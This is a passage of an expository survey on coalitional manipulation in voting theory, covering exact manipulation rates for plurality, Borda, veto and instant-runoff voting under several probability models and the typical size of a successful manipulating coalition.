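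This ranking is almost the opposite of the one from small electorates, where Borda had a high Nitzan–Kelly index and instant-runoff voting often had the lowest. The two measures are compatible because leverage depends only on a rule's worst profile, however rare that profile is. Under instant-runoff voting, a single vote can occasionally change the order of elimination and with it the whole result, which gives the rule high leverage.

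## How often a coalition of any size can succeed with three candidates

Under rules such as plurality and Borda, the chance that one voter can manipulate falls towards zero as the electorate grows, but the chance that a coalition can generally doesn't. A rule's *coalitional manipulation rate* is the share of profiles at which some group of voters, of any size, can get a winner they all prefer while everyone else votes sincerely. This rate can be 30% or 50% even with millions of voters. Researchers have calculated it exactly for several rules with three candidates.

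### Turning manipulation into a volume

Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, so a tally of the votes consists of six numbers. Dividing each by the number of voters gives six shares that add up to 1. Certain linear inequalities in these shares determine whether a coalition can succeed.

Pritchard and Wilson, in *Exact results on manipulability of positional voting rules*, derived the inequalities for every rule that gives fixed points for each place on the ballot. Let first place be worth 1 point, second place λ points and last place nothing. Then λ is 0 for plurality, 1/2 for Borda and 1 for veto. Suppose A wins and a coalition wants B. Its members must prefer B to A, so they hold the rankings BAC, BCA or CBA. The BAC voters can move A from second place to last, which closes the gap by λ each. The CBA voters can move B from second place to first, which closes it by 1 − λ each. The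 BCA voters already rank B first and A last. With scores measured in points per voter, a large electorate is manipulable in favour of B if both of these hold:

- A's lead over B is less than λ × (share of BAC) + (1 − λ) × (share of CBA)
- B's score + (1 − λ) × (share of CBA) is more than (1 + λ)/3

The first condition lets B overtake A. The second requires B to end up with more than the average score, which any winner must do because the total number of points is fixed. If B beats the average, the coalition can divide its second places between A and C so that neither overtakes B.

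The second condition explains why Borda could not be manipulated at the first eleven-voter profile (5 BAC, 4 ACB, 2 CAB). On the usual 2–1–0 scale, B had 10 points, below the average of 11. No voter ranked the candidates CBA, so B's score could not rise.

In small electorates the inequalities can slightly overcount the situations in which a coalition can succeed, because voters can't split their ballots. Pritchard and Wilson give an example with 4 points for first place, 3 for second and none for last. Three voters rank BAC, one ranks ACB and one ranks CAB, so A has 16 points, B has 12 and C has 7. Each BAC voter who moves A to last place transfers 3 points from A to C. After one change A still leads with 13, and after two C leads with 13. One and a half changes would elect B, with 12 points to 11.5 each for A and C. This problem never arises for plurality, Borda or veto, and it disappears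 for the other rules as the electorate grows.

Under Impartial Anonymous Culture every tally is equally likely, so in a large electorate every combination of the six shares is equally likely too. These combinations form a five-dimensional shape, since the sixth share follows from the other five. Each inequality cuts the shape along a flat boundary, leaving *convex polytopes*, the higher-dimensional versions of convex polygons. The manipulation rate is the fraction of the shape's volume in which a coalition can succeed.

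Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, so the calculation requires a 23-dimensional polytope. *Computations of volumes and Ehrhart series in four candidates elections* (2017) reports that Normaliz was the only program its authors knew of that could handle such polytopes.

### Plurality: 7/24

For plurality, the volume is easy to find by hand. Let a, b and c be the shares of first places for A, B and C. If A has k first places, those k voters can split between the rankings ABC and ACB in k + 1 ways, and likewise for B and C. The number of tallies with given first-place shares is therefore roughly proportional to abc. Scaling to a total probability of 1 gives the density 120abc.

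Suppose A wins. If a is more than 1/2, no coalition can succeed, because A's supporters won't change their ballots and nobody can outvote them. Adding up the density over all values of b and c leaves 20a(1 − a)³ for a alone. The probability that some candidate has a majority of first places is then

3 × ∫ 20a(1 − a)³ da, from 1/2 to 1, = 9/16

If a is less than 1/2, a coalition for B needs the C supporters who rank B second, and it fails if their share of all voters is less than a − b. Given the first-place shares, every split of C's supporters is equally likely, so the coalition fails with probability (a − b)/c. A coalition for C fails with probability (a − c)/b, and the two failures are independent. For example, with shares of 45%, 35% and 20%, a coalition for B fails with probability 1/2 and a coalition for C fails with probability 5/7, so the profile is immune with probability 5/14, or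 about 36%.

Multiplying the density by both chances cancels b and c from the front and leaves 120a(a − b)(a − c). Adding this up over b and c gives 20a(3a − 1)³. A plurality winner has at least a third of the first places, so the probability of an immune profile without a majority is

3 × ∫ 20a(3a − 1)³ da, from 1/3 to 1/2, = 7/48

In total, 9/16 + 7/48 = 17/24 of profiles are immune, and the remaining 7/24, or about 29.2%, are manipulable. Dominique Lepelley and Boniface Mbih first obtained this value in 1987. Outright majorities account for more than three-quarters of the immune profiles.

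### Veto and Borda: about half

Veto gives a majority no such protection, since it ignores first places. Let u, v and w be the shares of *last* places for A, B and C, with A winning because u is the smallest. The only useful move for B is for BAC voters to move A to last place instead of C. The two conditions above then become:

- the share of BAC voters is more than v − u
- v is less than 1/3

If v is above 1/3, the coalition must move so many last places off C that C wins before B does. If v is below 1/3, w must be above 1/3, so a coalition could elect only one rival.

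The density of the last-place shares is 120uvw, and the share of BAC voters is equally likely to be anything from 0 to w. The first condition therefore holds with probability 1 − (v − u)/w. Multiplying by the density gives 120uv(1 − 2v), and adding this up over u from 0 to v gives 60v³(1 − 2v). There are six ways to choose the winner and the rival, so the rate is

6 × ∫ 60v³(1 − 2v) dv, from 0 to 1/3, = 14/27

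or about 51.9%.

Borda lies between plurality and veto in its definition but is almost as manipulable as veto. Both the BAC and the CBA voters can help B, which makes the polytopes much more complicated. In *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis*, Wilson and Pritchard used software for computing volumes to find the exact rate, which earlier researchers had only estimated. It is 132,953/264,600, or about 50.2%.

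For 150 voters, Pritchard and Wilson calculate that a coalition can succeed 29.2% of the time under plurality, 42.5% under the rule with points 3–1–0, 49.7% under Borda, 53.8% under 3–2–0 and 50.4% under veto. Even a few points for second place raise the rate considerably. Wilson and Pritchard suggest that plurality may have the lowest limiting rate of all fixed-points rules under this model, but they had no proof.

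### Exact counts for a given number of voters

The volume of a polytope gives the rate for very large electorates. For a given number of voters n, the exact calculation counts the points inside the polytope that correspond to whole numbers of voters. Eugène Ehrhart developed the theory of such counts in the 1960s. Social choice theorists had partly reinvented it before Lepelley, Louichi and Smaoui credited him in *On Ehrhart polynomials and probability calculations in voting theory*. Wilson and Pritchard arrived at the same approach independently.

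The simplest case is the number of all possible tallies, which for three candidates is

(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4)(n + 5) / 120

This is a polynomial in n, and the coefficient of n⁵, 1/120, is the volume of the whole shape. By Ehrhart's theory, the count for any polytope follows a similar formula if its corners have whole-number coordinates. If the coordinates are fractional, as they usually are in voting problems, the count cycles through several polynomials as n increases, all with the volume as their leading coefficient.

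For plurality the formulas repeat every 12 voters. When n is a multiple of 12, the number of manipulable tallies with A first, B second and C third is

(7/17280)n⁵ + (1/108)n⁴ + (3/32)n³ + (15/32)n² + (137/120)n + 1

With 96 voters, the formula gives 4,176,821. Multiplying by 6 for the possible orders of the candidates and dividing by the 79,208,745 possible tallies gives about 31.6%. This is a little above the limit of 29.2%, partly because this version of the formula counts ties as successes. The leading coefficient gives the same limit, since 6 × 120 × 7/17280 = 7/24.

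Borda's formulas may repeat only every 2,520 voters, which makes a complete set hard to produce. To fit them, Wilson and Pritchard would have needed the first 15,120 counts, and their software failed when they tried. Calculating the volume avoids this problem because it requires only the leading coefficient.

For moderate electorates, a computer can instead check each tally in turn. Pritchard and Wilson did this for up to 150 voters, breaking ties at random. A manipulator in their model must improve the chances of winning in a way that any voter with that ranking would welcome. These are their rates under Impartial Anonymous Culture, with the limits from the volumes:

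| Voters | Plurality | Borda | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 0.321 | 0.214 |
| 6 | 0.208 | 0.351 | 0.305 |
| 12 | 0.276 | 0.429 | 0.384 |
| 150 | 0.292 | 0.497 | 0.504 |
| Limit | 0.292 | 0.502 | 0.519 |

Plurality's rate is zero with three voters because ties are broken at random. If the voters all have different first choices, each candidate has an equal chance of winning, and a voter does not necessarily prefer their second choice to that lottery.

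### Why runoffs resist coalitions

*The vulnerability of four social choice functions to coalitional manipulation of preferences* (Lepelley and Mbih, 1994) derives exact vulnerability rates for plurality, veto and a runoff version of each. Plurality with runoff, which is the same rule as instant-runoff voting when there are three candidates, was the least vulnerable of the four.

A runoff protects a Condorcet winner who has more than a third of the first places. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner and a coalition wants B to win. If A reaches the final against B, A wins, because the majority who prefer A to B all vote sincerely. The coalition therefore has to eliminate A in the first round, but a candidate with more than a third of the first places can't come last of three. Under plurality, A would need more than half of the first places to be equally safe.

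This argument gives a limit on the rate under Impartial Anonymous Culture. A Condorcet winner exists with probability 15/16. By a calculation like the one for plurality, the probability that there is a Condorcet winner with less than a third of the first places is

3 × ∫ 20a⁴ da, from 0 to 1/3, = 4/81

So at least 15/16 − 4/81 of profiles are immune, and at most 11.2% are manipulable. At least 1/16, or 6.25%, are manipulable, because without a Condorcet winner, some majority prefers another candidate to the runoff winner and can elect that candidate by ranking them first. Even the upper bound is well under half of plurality's 29.2%.

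Even a Condorcet winner below the one-third mark is not always easy to remove. Take 100 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | A | B | C |
| 12 | A | C | B |
| 25 | B | A | C |
| 18 | B | C | A |
| 20 | C | A | B |
| 5 | C | B | A |

A has 32 first-place votes, B has 43 and C has 25. C drops out and A beats B 52–48. If eight of the voters who rank the candidates B, C, A put C first instead, A has 32 first-place votes, B has 35 and C has 33. A then drops out, and B beats C 55–45. But if only 12 of A's supporters ranked B second and the other 20 ranked C second, the same change would elect C by 53–47. B's supporters have to give C enough votes to eliminate A, but not so many that C wins the final round.

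### Borda and Copeland

Favardin, Lepelley and Serais (2002) compared Borda with Copeland's method, a Condorcet-consistent rule based on head-to-head contests. They derived exact formulas for manipulation by a single voter and found that Borda was always substantially more vulnerable. For coalitions, the Borda calculation was too complex for a general formula, but their results for small electorates also suggested that Borda was more vulnerable.

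A bound for large electorates supports them. Under Copeland's method, a coalition that wants B can't stop a Condorcet winner A from beating B. It can at most create a cycle in which each candidate wins one contest and loses one. All three then tie, and alphabetical tie-breaking always elects A, so no coalition can succeed when A is the Condorcet winner.

If B is the Condorcet winner, voters who prefer A to B can try to make C beat B. They fail if more than half the voters rank B first. Under Impartial Anonymous Culture, each candidate has a 1/8 probability of being a Condorcet winner without a majority of first places. Adding the cases for B and C to the 1/16 of profiles without a Condorcet winner gives Copeland a rate of at most 5/16, or about 31%, compared with 50% for Borda. A fairer tie-break would change Copeland's figure even in the largest electorates, because this manipulation succeeds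 only by producing a three-way tie.

However, *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation* also shows that Borda is not more manipulable than Copeland's method at every profile. Suppose 5 voters rank BAC, 3 rank ABC and 3 rank CBA. B wins both head-to-head contests 8–3. If the three ABC voters report ACB, C beats B 6–5, which creates a cycle and elects A under Copeland's method. Under Borda, the same change lowers B's score only from 16 to 13 while A stays at 11, so B still wins.

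### If the other voters respond

All these rates assume that voters outside the coalition vote sincerely even if they expect a manipulation. Suppose A has 40% of the first places, B has 35% and C has 25%, with 10% of all voters ranking CBA and 15% ranking CAB. Under plurality, A wins if everyone votes sincerely, but B wins with 45% if the CBA voters join B's supporters in voting for B. If the CAB voters respond by voting for A, A wins with 55%.

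Under plurality this response works whenever a majority prefers the original winner to the new one. If the majority instead prefers the new winner, the coalition can simply outvote everyone else. A manipulation therefore survives only if the sincere winner loses some head-to-head contest. Wilson and Pritchard report that when a Condorcet winner exists, plurality elects them with probability 119/135 under Impartial Anonymous Culture. Since a Condorcet winner exists with probability 15/16, the share of profiles with a manipulation that survives a response is

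1 − (15/16) × (119/135) = 25/144

or about 17.4%, compared with 29.2% without responses. The same reasoning works for maximin, where any majority can also force its candidate to win. Maximin always elects a Condorcet winner, so its rate with responses is only 1/16.

This is just one way to model responses. Coalition members might also abandon the coalition's plan, or voters might react only to threats they find credible. How the rules rank depends on these assumptions, and Borda and Nanson's method each rank best under some of them.

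### Impartial Culture and its limits

Under Impartial Culture, plurality's advantage disappears. With a million voters, each candidate gets about 333,000 first places, while about 500,000 voters prefer any given rival to the winner. If they all vote for that rival, the rival wins. Plurality's rate therefore tends to 1 as the number of voters grows.

This follows from the two conditions for nearly all fixed-points rules. Each of the six rankings has about n/6 supporters, far more than a coalition needs to close the narrow gaps between scores and satisfy both conditions. Veto is the exception because its CBA voters cannot raise B's score, so B must already be above average. The runner-up is equally likely to be above or below average, so veto's rate tends to 1/2. Pritchard and Wilson (2009) proved that two similar conditions determine whether a coalition can succeed under Impartial Culture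 for any number of candidates.

Exact figures for smaller electorates, from Pritchard and Wilson's earlier paper, show how quickly the rules approach these limits:

| Voters | Plurality | Borda | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 0.309 | 0.424 | 0.175 |
| 12 | 0.498 | 0.644 | 0.243 |
| 150 | 0.982 | 0.996 | 0.413 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Veto's rate depends heavily on whether the number of voters is divisible by three. It is 44% with ten voters and 24% with twelve. A rule very close to veto, with points 10–9–0, has a rate of 83% with 150 voters, although its rate approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

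Veto has the highest limit of these three rules under Impartial Anonymous Culture and the lowest under Impartial Culture. Pritchard and Wilson attribute the reversal to the kind of election each model produces. Large leads are common under Impartial Anonymous Culture, and plurality protects them well. Elections are close under Impartial Culture, and a veto coalition often accidentally helps the wrong candidate, a danger that a plurality coalition doesn't face.

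*Statistical Manipulatability of Social Choice Functions* (Kim and Roush, 1996) examines rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike in large electorates. With three candidates, the highest probability of immunity such a rule can achieve is strictly between 0 and 1. So no such rule is almost always immune, but such a rule need not fail as plurality and Borda do. According to Durand, Kim and Roush also covered maximin and Coombs's rule, but not the two-round system or instant-runoff voting.

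Maximin has the same problem as plurality. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner and everyone who prefers B to A reports BCA. About half the voters still prefer B to A, so B's worst pairwise score stays near n/2. But only the voters who rank A first now rank A above C, so A's worst score falls to about n/3. C's is about the same, so B wins.

By contrast, Lepelley and Valognes proved in 1999 that the rate for instant-runoff voting with three candidates tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1 under Impartial Culture. By the one-third test, no coalition can succeed against a Condorcet winner who has even slightly more than a third of the first places, and in a large electorate random variation often puts the winner above that threshold. When there is no Condorcet winner, a coalition can always succeed. Each case has a positive probability however many voters there are.

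### As voters become more alike

The *Pólya–Eggenberger urn model* extends the urn that produces the two cultures. After each draw, a fixed number of extra copies of the drawn slip is added to the urn. This number is zero for Impartial Culture and one for Impartial Anonymous Culture, but the model allows any number. Adding more copies makes voters more likely to agree. The probability that the second voter has the same ranking as the first is 1/6 with no extra copies, 2/7 with one and 3/8 with two.

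Lepelley and Valognes (2003), in *Voting Rules, Manipulability and Social Homogeneity*, used this approach to study eight rules with three candidates. The order of the rules depended heavily on *social homogeneity*, their term for the tendency of voters to have similar preferences. This fits the reversal of plurality and veto between the two cultures. But they found that instant-runoff voting was the least manipulable of the eight at every level of homogeneity.

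Plurality quickly becomes less susceptible to manipulation as voters become more alike. With two extra copies, every combination of first-place shares is equally likely in a large electorate. Some candidate then has a majority with probability 3/4, up from 9/16 with one copy, so plurality's rate is at most 25%. As more copies are added, a majority becomes almost certain and the rate falls towards zero. Similarity among voters does not protect veto in the same way. Even if all voters rank the candidates ABC, neither A nor B has any last places, so A has no lead over B.

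## How many voters a successful coalition needs

Under Impartial Culture, some coalition can almost always manipulate plurality or Borda in a large electorate. The coalitional manipulation rate doesn't show whether that coalition needs fifty members or half a million, which matters because a small group is much easier to organise. For most common rules, the number needed is of order √n, where n is the number of voters.

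### Why the square root matters

In a three-candidate plurality election under Impartial Culture, each voter adds 1 to A's lead over B with probability 1/3, subtracts 1 with probability 1/3, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This change has mean 0 and variance 2/3. Voters are independent, so the variances add, and the lead after n votes has a standard deviation of √(2n/3). This is about 82 votes for 10,000 voters and 816 for a million, so the typical gap grows only tenfold when the electorate grows a hundredfold.

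The winner's lead over the runner-up is usually smaller than the gap between two candidates chosen in advance. Pritchard and Slinko, in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, calculated that this lead averages 0.488√n in large electorates, or 488 votes with a million voters. If A leads B, each voter with the ranking C B A who switches to B closes the gap by one vote. About 167,000 voters in a million hold that ranking, far more than are needed to overcome the average lead.

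Much smaller coalitions almost always fail. Ten voters in an electorate of a million can succeed only if the top two candidates are within about ten votes of each other, which happens about 1.5% of the time. For a single voter, the chance of a close enough margin is about 0.15%.

### From a conjecture to a general law

Pattanaik conjectured in 1975 that a single voter is less likely to be able to manipulate a larger election. Elisha Pazner and Eugene Wesley proved in 1978 that under plurality this probability falls to zero as the number of voters, n, grows. They noted that the same holds for coalitions of n^p voters if p is below 1/2. A year later Bezalel Peleg extended the result to a class of rules that includes every rule awarding a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking. He assumed only that voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, and that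 every ranking has a positive probability. Xia, who traces this history, found Peleg's version for coalitions in a footnote.

Fristrup and Keiding proved in 1989 that the probability that a single voter can manipulate plurality falls at least as fast as 1/√n. In 2002 Arkadii Slinko proved the same bound for many other rules, including plurality with runoff, and showed that the probability falls no faster than this under plurality.

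Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein (2007) then studied groups larger than √n, but asked the slightly different question of whether one particular group of voters can elect a candidate of its choice. For most rules that award fixed points, a group much smaller than √n almost never can, and a group much larger almost always can. The group's size is therefore usually enough to predict whether it will succeed. According to *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009), they suggested that this strengthens the case against relying on computational hardness.

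Xia and Vincent Conitzer (2008) extended the result to nearly all common rules. If the coalition has order n^p members and p is below 1/2, its chance of success is at most of order n^(p − 1/2). If p is above 1/2, its chance of failure is exponentially small. The first bound can fall slowly. For p = 0.4, n^(p − 1/2) is still 0.25 with a million voters and reaches 0.1 only with ten billion.

Their result covers *generalized scoring rules*. A rule belongs to this class if the winner depends only on the signs of a fixed list of linear expressions in the tally. Borda with three candidates needs three expressions, one for each pair of candidates. A's lead over B, for example, is

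ABC + 2 ACB + CAB − BAC − 2 BCA − CBA

where each ranking stands for the number of voters who hold it. At the first eleven-voter profile (5 BAC, 4 ACB, 2 CAB) this is 8 + 2 − 5 = 5, which matches the scores of 15 and 10. Instant-runoff voting with three candidates needs six expressions, three to compare first places and three for the head-to-head contests. Maximin and Copeland's method also belong to the class. Dodgson's rule, an exception, elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner.

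### No sudden jump in power

These results do not cover coalitions whose size is close to √n. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) addressed this case in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* by studying coalitions of c√n voters for a fixed number c. They assumed that voters draw rankings independently from one distribution that gives every ranking positive probability, and that the rule treats voters alike and gives every candidate at least some fixed chance of winning.

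For generalized scoring rules, a coalition's chance of being able to change the winner rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as c grows, and so does its chance of being able to elect any candidate it chooses. Both results hold for a particular coalition and for the best-placed coalition of the same size. These probabilities include cases where the members do not prefer the new winner, which is why they reach 1 even for veto.

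Mossel and colleagues see this as more evidence against the hardness defence, because in many computational problems the hardest cases cluster around a sharp threshold, while problems with a smooth transition are often easy. Their theorem doesn't prove that manipulation is easy near √n. Toby Walsh's earlier experiments on veto and instant-runoff voting had also found smooth transitions, including with correlated voters and real ballots.

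The result for large coalitions also holds without the restriction to generalized scoring rules. If a candidate wins with at least some fixed probability, then changing on the order of √n ballots is enough to make that candidate win in almost every random profile. A coalition somewhat larger than that will almost certainly include enough voters with each ranking to make the changes.

Mossel and colleagues also give a formula for a large enough value of c, which is very conservative because it has to hold for every rule that meets the assumptions. For three candidates under Impartial Culture, the formula gives a c of about 464 for a 95% chance that the coalition can elect any candidate it chooses, or 464,000 voters out of a million. Under plurality, about 1,900 are enough, because when a random group of k voters all switch to one candidate, that candidate's margin over each rival rises by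 about k votes.

The result for small coalitions would not hold without the restriction. Suppose a rule divides the number of voters who rank A first by three and elects A, B or C according to the remainder. This rule treats all voters alike, but a single voter can change the winner in an electorate of any size.

### The growth rate for common rules

Xia proved in 2023 that under Impartial Culture, the probability that a coalition of at most k voters can manipulate is

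Θ(min(k/√n, 1))

The Θ means that, for large enough n, the probability lies between two positive multiples of the expression in brackets. These multiples can depend on the rule and the number of candidates, but not on k or n. Roughly speaking, each extra manipulator raises the probability by an amount of order 1/√n, until the coalition's size reaches order √n.

The theorem covers all rules with fixed whole-number points, instant-runoff voting, maximin, Copeland's method and two other Condorcet-consistent rules, *ranked pairs* and *Schulze's method*. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head victories from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Schulze's method compares two candidates by the strongest chain of victories from each to the other, where a chain's strength is the margin of its narrowest victory.

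For most of these rules, the result was new even for a single manipulator. The best earlier lower bound for instant-runoff voting, of order 1/n⁶⁷, came from a theorem about all rules that are far from dictatorship. With 1,000 voters, 1/n⁶⁷ is 10⁻²⁰¹, while 1/√n is about 3%.

The same formula holds for the margin of victory. A coalition that can manipulate can change the winner, so the margin of victory is never larger than the smallest manipulating coalition. Under plurality it is about half as large, because a supporter of the winner who switches to the runner-up closes the gap by two votes. Under veto with three candidates, about half of large elections have no manipulating coalition of any size, but the margin of victory is still of order √n.

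The margin of victory is also useful outside the study of manipulation. Mossel and colleagues mention audits after electronic elections, which check whether software or hardware faults led to the wrong result. A fast way to compute the margin would help auditors.

Xia also studied coalitions that want the candidate with the *lowest* score to win. With m candidates, their probability of success is of order (k/√n)^(m − 1) for every rule with fixed whole-number points except veto, under which they can't succeed. When k is a tenth of √n, this expression is 0.01 for three candidates and 0.001 for four. Such a coalition can succeed only if all the candidates have nearly equal scores, whereas an ordinary coalition needs only the top two to be close.

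### Unequal voters and altered ballots

Xia's theorem does not depend on every ranking being equally likely for every voter. His *semi-random model* produces the ballots in three steps:

1. An adversary gives each voter a distribution over rankings, chosen from a permitted set.
2. Each voter independently draws a ranking from their distribution.
3. A second adversary may alter up to a fixed fraction of the ballots.

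The adversaries represent worst-case assumptions about the electorate and are separate from the manipulators. Every permitted distribution gives each ranking at least some minimum probability.

First suppose that the second adversary can't alter any ballots. One of Xia's examples permits two distributions. The first gives ABC, ACB and BCA a probability of 1/4 each and the other rankings 1/12 each, and the second swaps these probabilities. If the adversary assigns half the voters to each distribution, all rankings are equally likely on average, and the probability of manipulation again has order k/√n. The same is true whenever some mixture of the permitted distributions makes all rankings equally likely. Whether or not such a mixture exists, the probability is at most of order k/√n for every generalized scoring rule.

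The proof treats each tally as a point in space. The tallies at which A wins form one region and those at which B wins form another, with flat boundaries between them. Each manipulator can move the tally only a short step, so k manipulators can push it from A's region into B's only if it starts within a distance proportional to k of the boundary. The random tally usually lands within a distance of order √n from its average. If the average is on the boundary, as it is under Impartial Culture, the tally lands close enough for k manipulators to change the winner from A to B with probability of order k/√n.

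The average can also be far from any boundary. Suppose each voter has a 40% chance of supporting A, 35% of supporting B and 25% of supporting C. In a million plurality votes, A leads B by 50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 865. A coalition of a few thousand voters has virtually no chance of manipulating the result, and success becomes likely only when the coalition reaches about 5% of the electorate. Shared opinions can therefore protect a large electorate from manipulation much better than its size alone.

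The argument was difficult to make exact because tallies are whole numbers. The usual bell-curve approximation can have an error of order 1/√n, which is as large as the probability that a single voter can manipulate, so Xia instead had to show that the strip contains enough whole-number tallies.

If the second adversary may alter any fixed fraction of the ballots, then under the rules in the theorem even one manipulator has a chance of success that stays above some positive constant as the electorate grows. In an election with a million ballots, altering 0.1% changes 1,000 of them, more than enough to close an average plurality gap of 488 votes. The adversary can bring the election so close to a tie that one voter can decide it. Xia acknowledges that the adversary is in effect doing the manipulators' work, so the result is better evidence that the k/√n law is fragile than that one voter is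 powerful.

### Rules with the same growth rate can differ

The theorem can't show which of these rules is least manipulable, as Durand points out. Two rules can have the same growth rate but different constants. Xia leaves the constants as an open problem and warns that those in his general bounds may be exponentially large in the number of candidates. With three candidates, plurality and veto both follow the law, even though a large enough coalition can almost always manipulate plurality and can manipulate veto only half the time.

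*Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026) contrasts Xia's limit on the number of manipulators with studies that allow coalitions of any size. Instant-runoff voting consistently ranks among the most resilient rules in those studies, but it has the same growth rate as plurality in Xia's theorem.

The growth rate also depends on the model of the electorate. *A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules*, by Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson, cites a bound that Slinko proved for Impartial Anonymous Culture. With n voters in total, a coalition of at most k voters can manipulate the result in at most a fraction Ck/n of tallies, where C is a constant that depends on the rule and the number of candidates. The bound holds for rules that give a different number of points to each place, and for runoff rules based on them.

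Slinko's bound doesn't cover plurality, which gives the same points to every place below first, but a direct calculation gives the same rate. With three candidates, the first-place shares a, b and c have density 120abc, so the winner leads by at most k votes with probability about 3.1k/n when k is small. A hundred voters in a million can therefore manipulate plurality about 0.03% of the time under Impartial Anonymous Culture, compared with 14% under Impartial Culture.

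### Calculating the smallest coalition

Pritchard and Wilson found the constants under Impartial Culture for rules that give a fixed number of points to each position on a ballot. They started from the smallest coalition that can manipulate at a given profile. Calculating this directly requires a variable for every ranking a member might hold and every ballot a member might cast, which means dozens of variables with five candidates. They showed that most of these variables are unnecessary in large electorates.

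The smallest coalition can always back the runner-up and recruit only voters who rank the runner-up immediately above the winner. Beyond that, all that matters about these voters is which place they give the runner-up. As in the three-candidate case, the coalition must close the winner's lead and raise the runner-up to at least the average score. Finding the fewest voters who can do this is a *linear program*, a problem of minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities. Pritchard and Wilson converted it into an equivalent problem with two variables, however many candidates there are.

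For example, suppose a million voters use Borda, and the scores are 1,000,700 for A, 999,900 for B and 999,400 for C. Each voter with the ranking BAC or CBA can close A's lead over B by one point, so the coalition needs 800 members. B is also 100 points below the average, and only CBA voters can raise B's score, so at least 100 of the 800 must be CBA voters.

Pritchard and Wilson's limiting formulas give the probability that a coalition of a given size is large enough. These are the values for three candidates and a million voters:

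| Coalition of at most | Plurality | Borda | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 voters | 14% | 8% | 13% |
| 250 voters | 34% | 20% | 29% |
| 500 voters | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| 1,000 voters | 89% | 66% | 50% |
| 2,000 voters | over 99% | 93% | 50% |

Only the ratio of the coalition size to √n matters, so the first row also applies to one manipulator among 100 voters. Its values are close to the Nitzan–Kelly indexes that Bednay and colleagues reproduced for 100 voters. The limiting formulas are therefore quite accurate for an electorate of that size.

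Borda resists small coalitions best, while veto is the most resistant to large ones. Borda does better than plurality because the gaps between candidates' scores tend to be larger. With three candidates scored 2–1–0 by n voters, one candidate's lead over another has a standard deviation of √(2n), compared with √(2n/3) under plurality. One manipulator can close the gap by one point under either rule, so a Borda coalition typically needs √3 times as many voters, or about 73% more.

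### Five or more candidates

With more candidates, Borda loses this advantage. Pritchard and Slinko calculated the average *threshold coalition size*, which is the winner's lead divided by the largest amount that one manipulator can take off it. For the rules below, this is the same as the average size of the smallest coalition in large electorates. Half-approval gives one point to each of a voter's top m/2 candidates, rounded down, so with three candidates it is the same as plurality. The table converts their constants into numbers of voters for an electorate of 1,000:

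| Candidates | Plurality | Borda | Half-approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 15.4 | 26.8 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 14.9 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 11.1 | 11.6 |
| 6 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 9.0 |

On the usual Borda scale with m candidates, a manipulator who ranks the runner-up just above the winner can close the gap by m − 2 points by moving the runner-up to the top and the winner to the bottom. The gap closes by one point with three candidates and eight with ten. Under half-approval, a manipulator can close the gap by at most one point. Among all rules that assign fixed points to each rank, Borda requires the largest coalition on average for three or four candidates, and half-approval does for five or more.

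Averages can hide differences at particular coalition sizes, so Pritchard and Wilson also compared the whole distributions. They say that one rule *dominates* another if it is no more manipulable at any coalition size. Borda and veto both dominate plurality for any number of candidates. No other rule with fixed points dominates Borda when there are three or four candidates, but half-approval does when there are five or more. No rule in this class dominates veto, because only veto leaves some large elections with no manipulating coalition. But this advantage has almost disappeared by six candidates, when veto and plurality are nearly indistinguishable.

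Conclusions from three-candidate elections, which most exact studies use, may not carry over to elections with more candidates. All the rules that Pritchard and Wilson examined are about equally manipulable with five candidates, and half-approval is clearly the least manipulable only with six or more. They caution that Impartial Culture becomes less convincing as candidates are added, because it assumes that all candidates are about equally popular.

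### Why average coalition size can mislead

Pritchard and Slinko originally planned to compare rules by the average size of the smallest manipulating coalition, leaving out elections that no coalition can manipulate. They dropped this measure when they found that it favours rules close to veto. With three candidates and a million voters, their formula gives averages of about 490 voters for plurality, 850 for Borda, 1,160 for a rule with points 100–90–0, and 7,900 for one with points 100–99–0. No rule is best by this measure, because moving the points closer to veto always raises the average, although veto itself averages only about 260.

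The reason is that the runner-up's score is below average in about half of all large elections under these rules. Under 100–99–0, a coalition can raise that score by only one point per CBA voter, so it needs a great many such voters. Under veto, it can't raise the score at all, so those elections have no manipulating coalition and the average leaves them out. Pritchard and Slinko therefore recommend the threshold coalition size, which doesn't have this bias, although it ignores the risk of a third candidate overtaking the other two.

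Simulated averages also depend on which elections are counted. John Chamberlin introduced the measure in 1985 and estimated it for four rules with three candidates. With 1,000 voters, the smallest successful coalition averaged 15.4 members under Borda, 12.4 under plurality, 11.6 under Coombs's rule and 5.9 under instant-runoff voting. The theoretical averages for Borda and plurality are higher, at 26.8 and 15.4. Pritchard and Slinko think this is probably because Chamberlin counted only profiles at which all four rules were manipulable, about 30% of the total, and these may be unusually easy to manipulate. His figures still suggest that instant-runoff voting, though coalitions can manipulate it less often than plurality or Borda, takes fewer voters to manipulate when manipulation is possible.

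### Finding the manipulators

One coalition may be harder to assemble than another of the same size. Reyhani and colleagues imagine an organiser who knows the tally, perhaps from polls, but not which voters hold which rankings. Their measure is the number of voters the organiser must interview, in random order, before those interviewed include a coalition that can manipulate.

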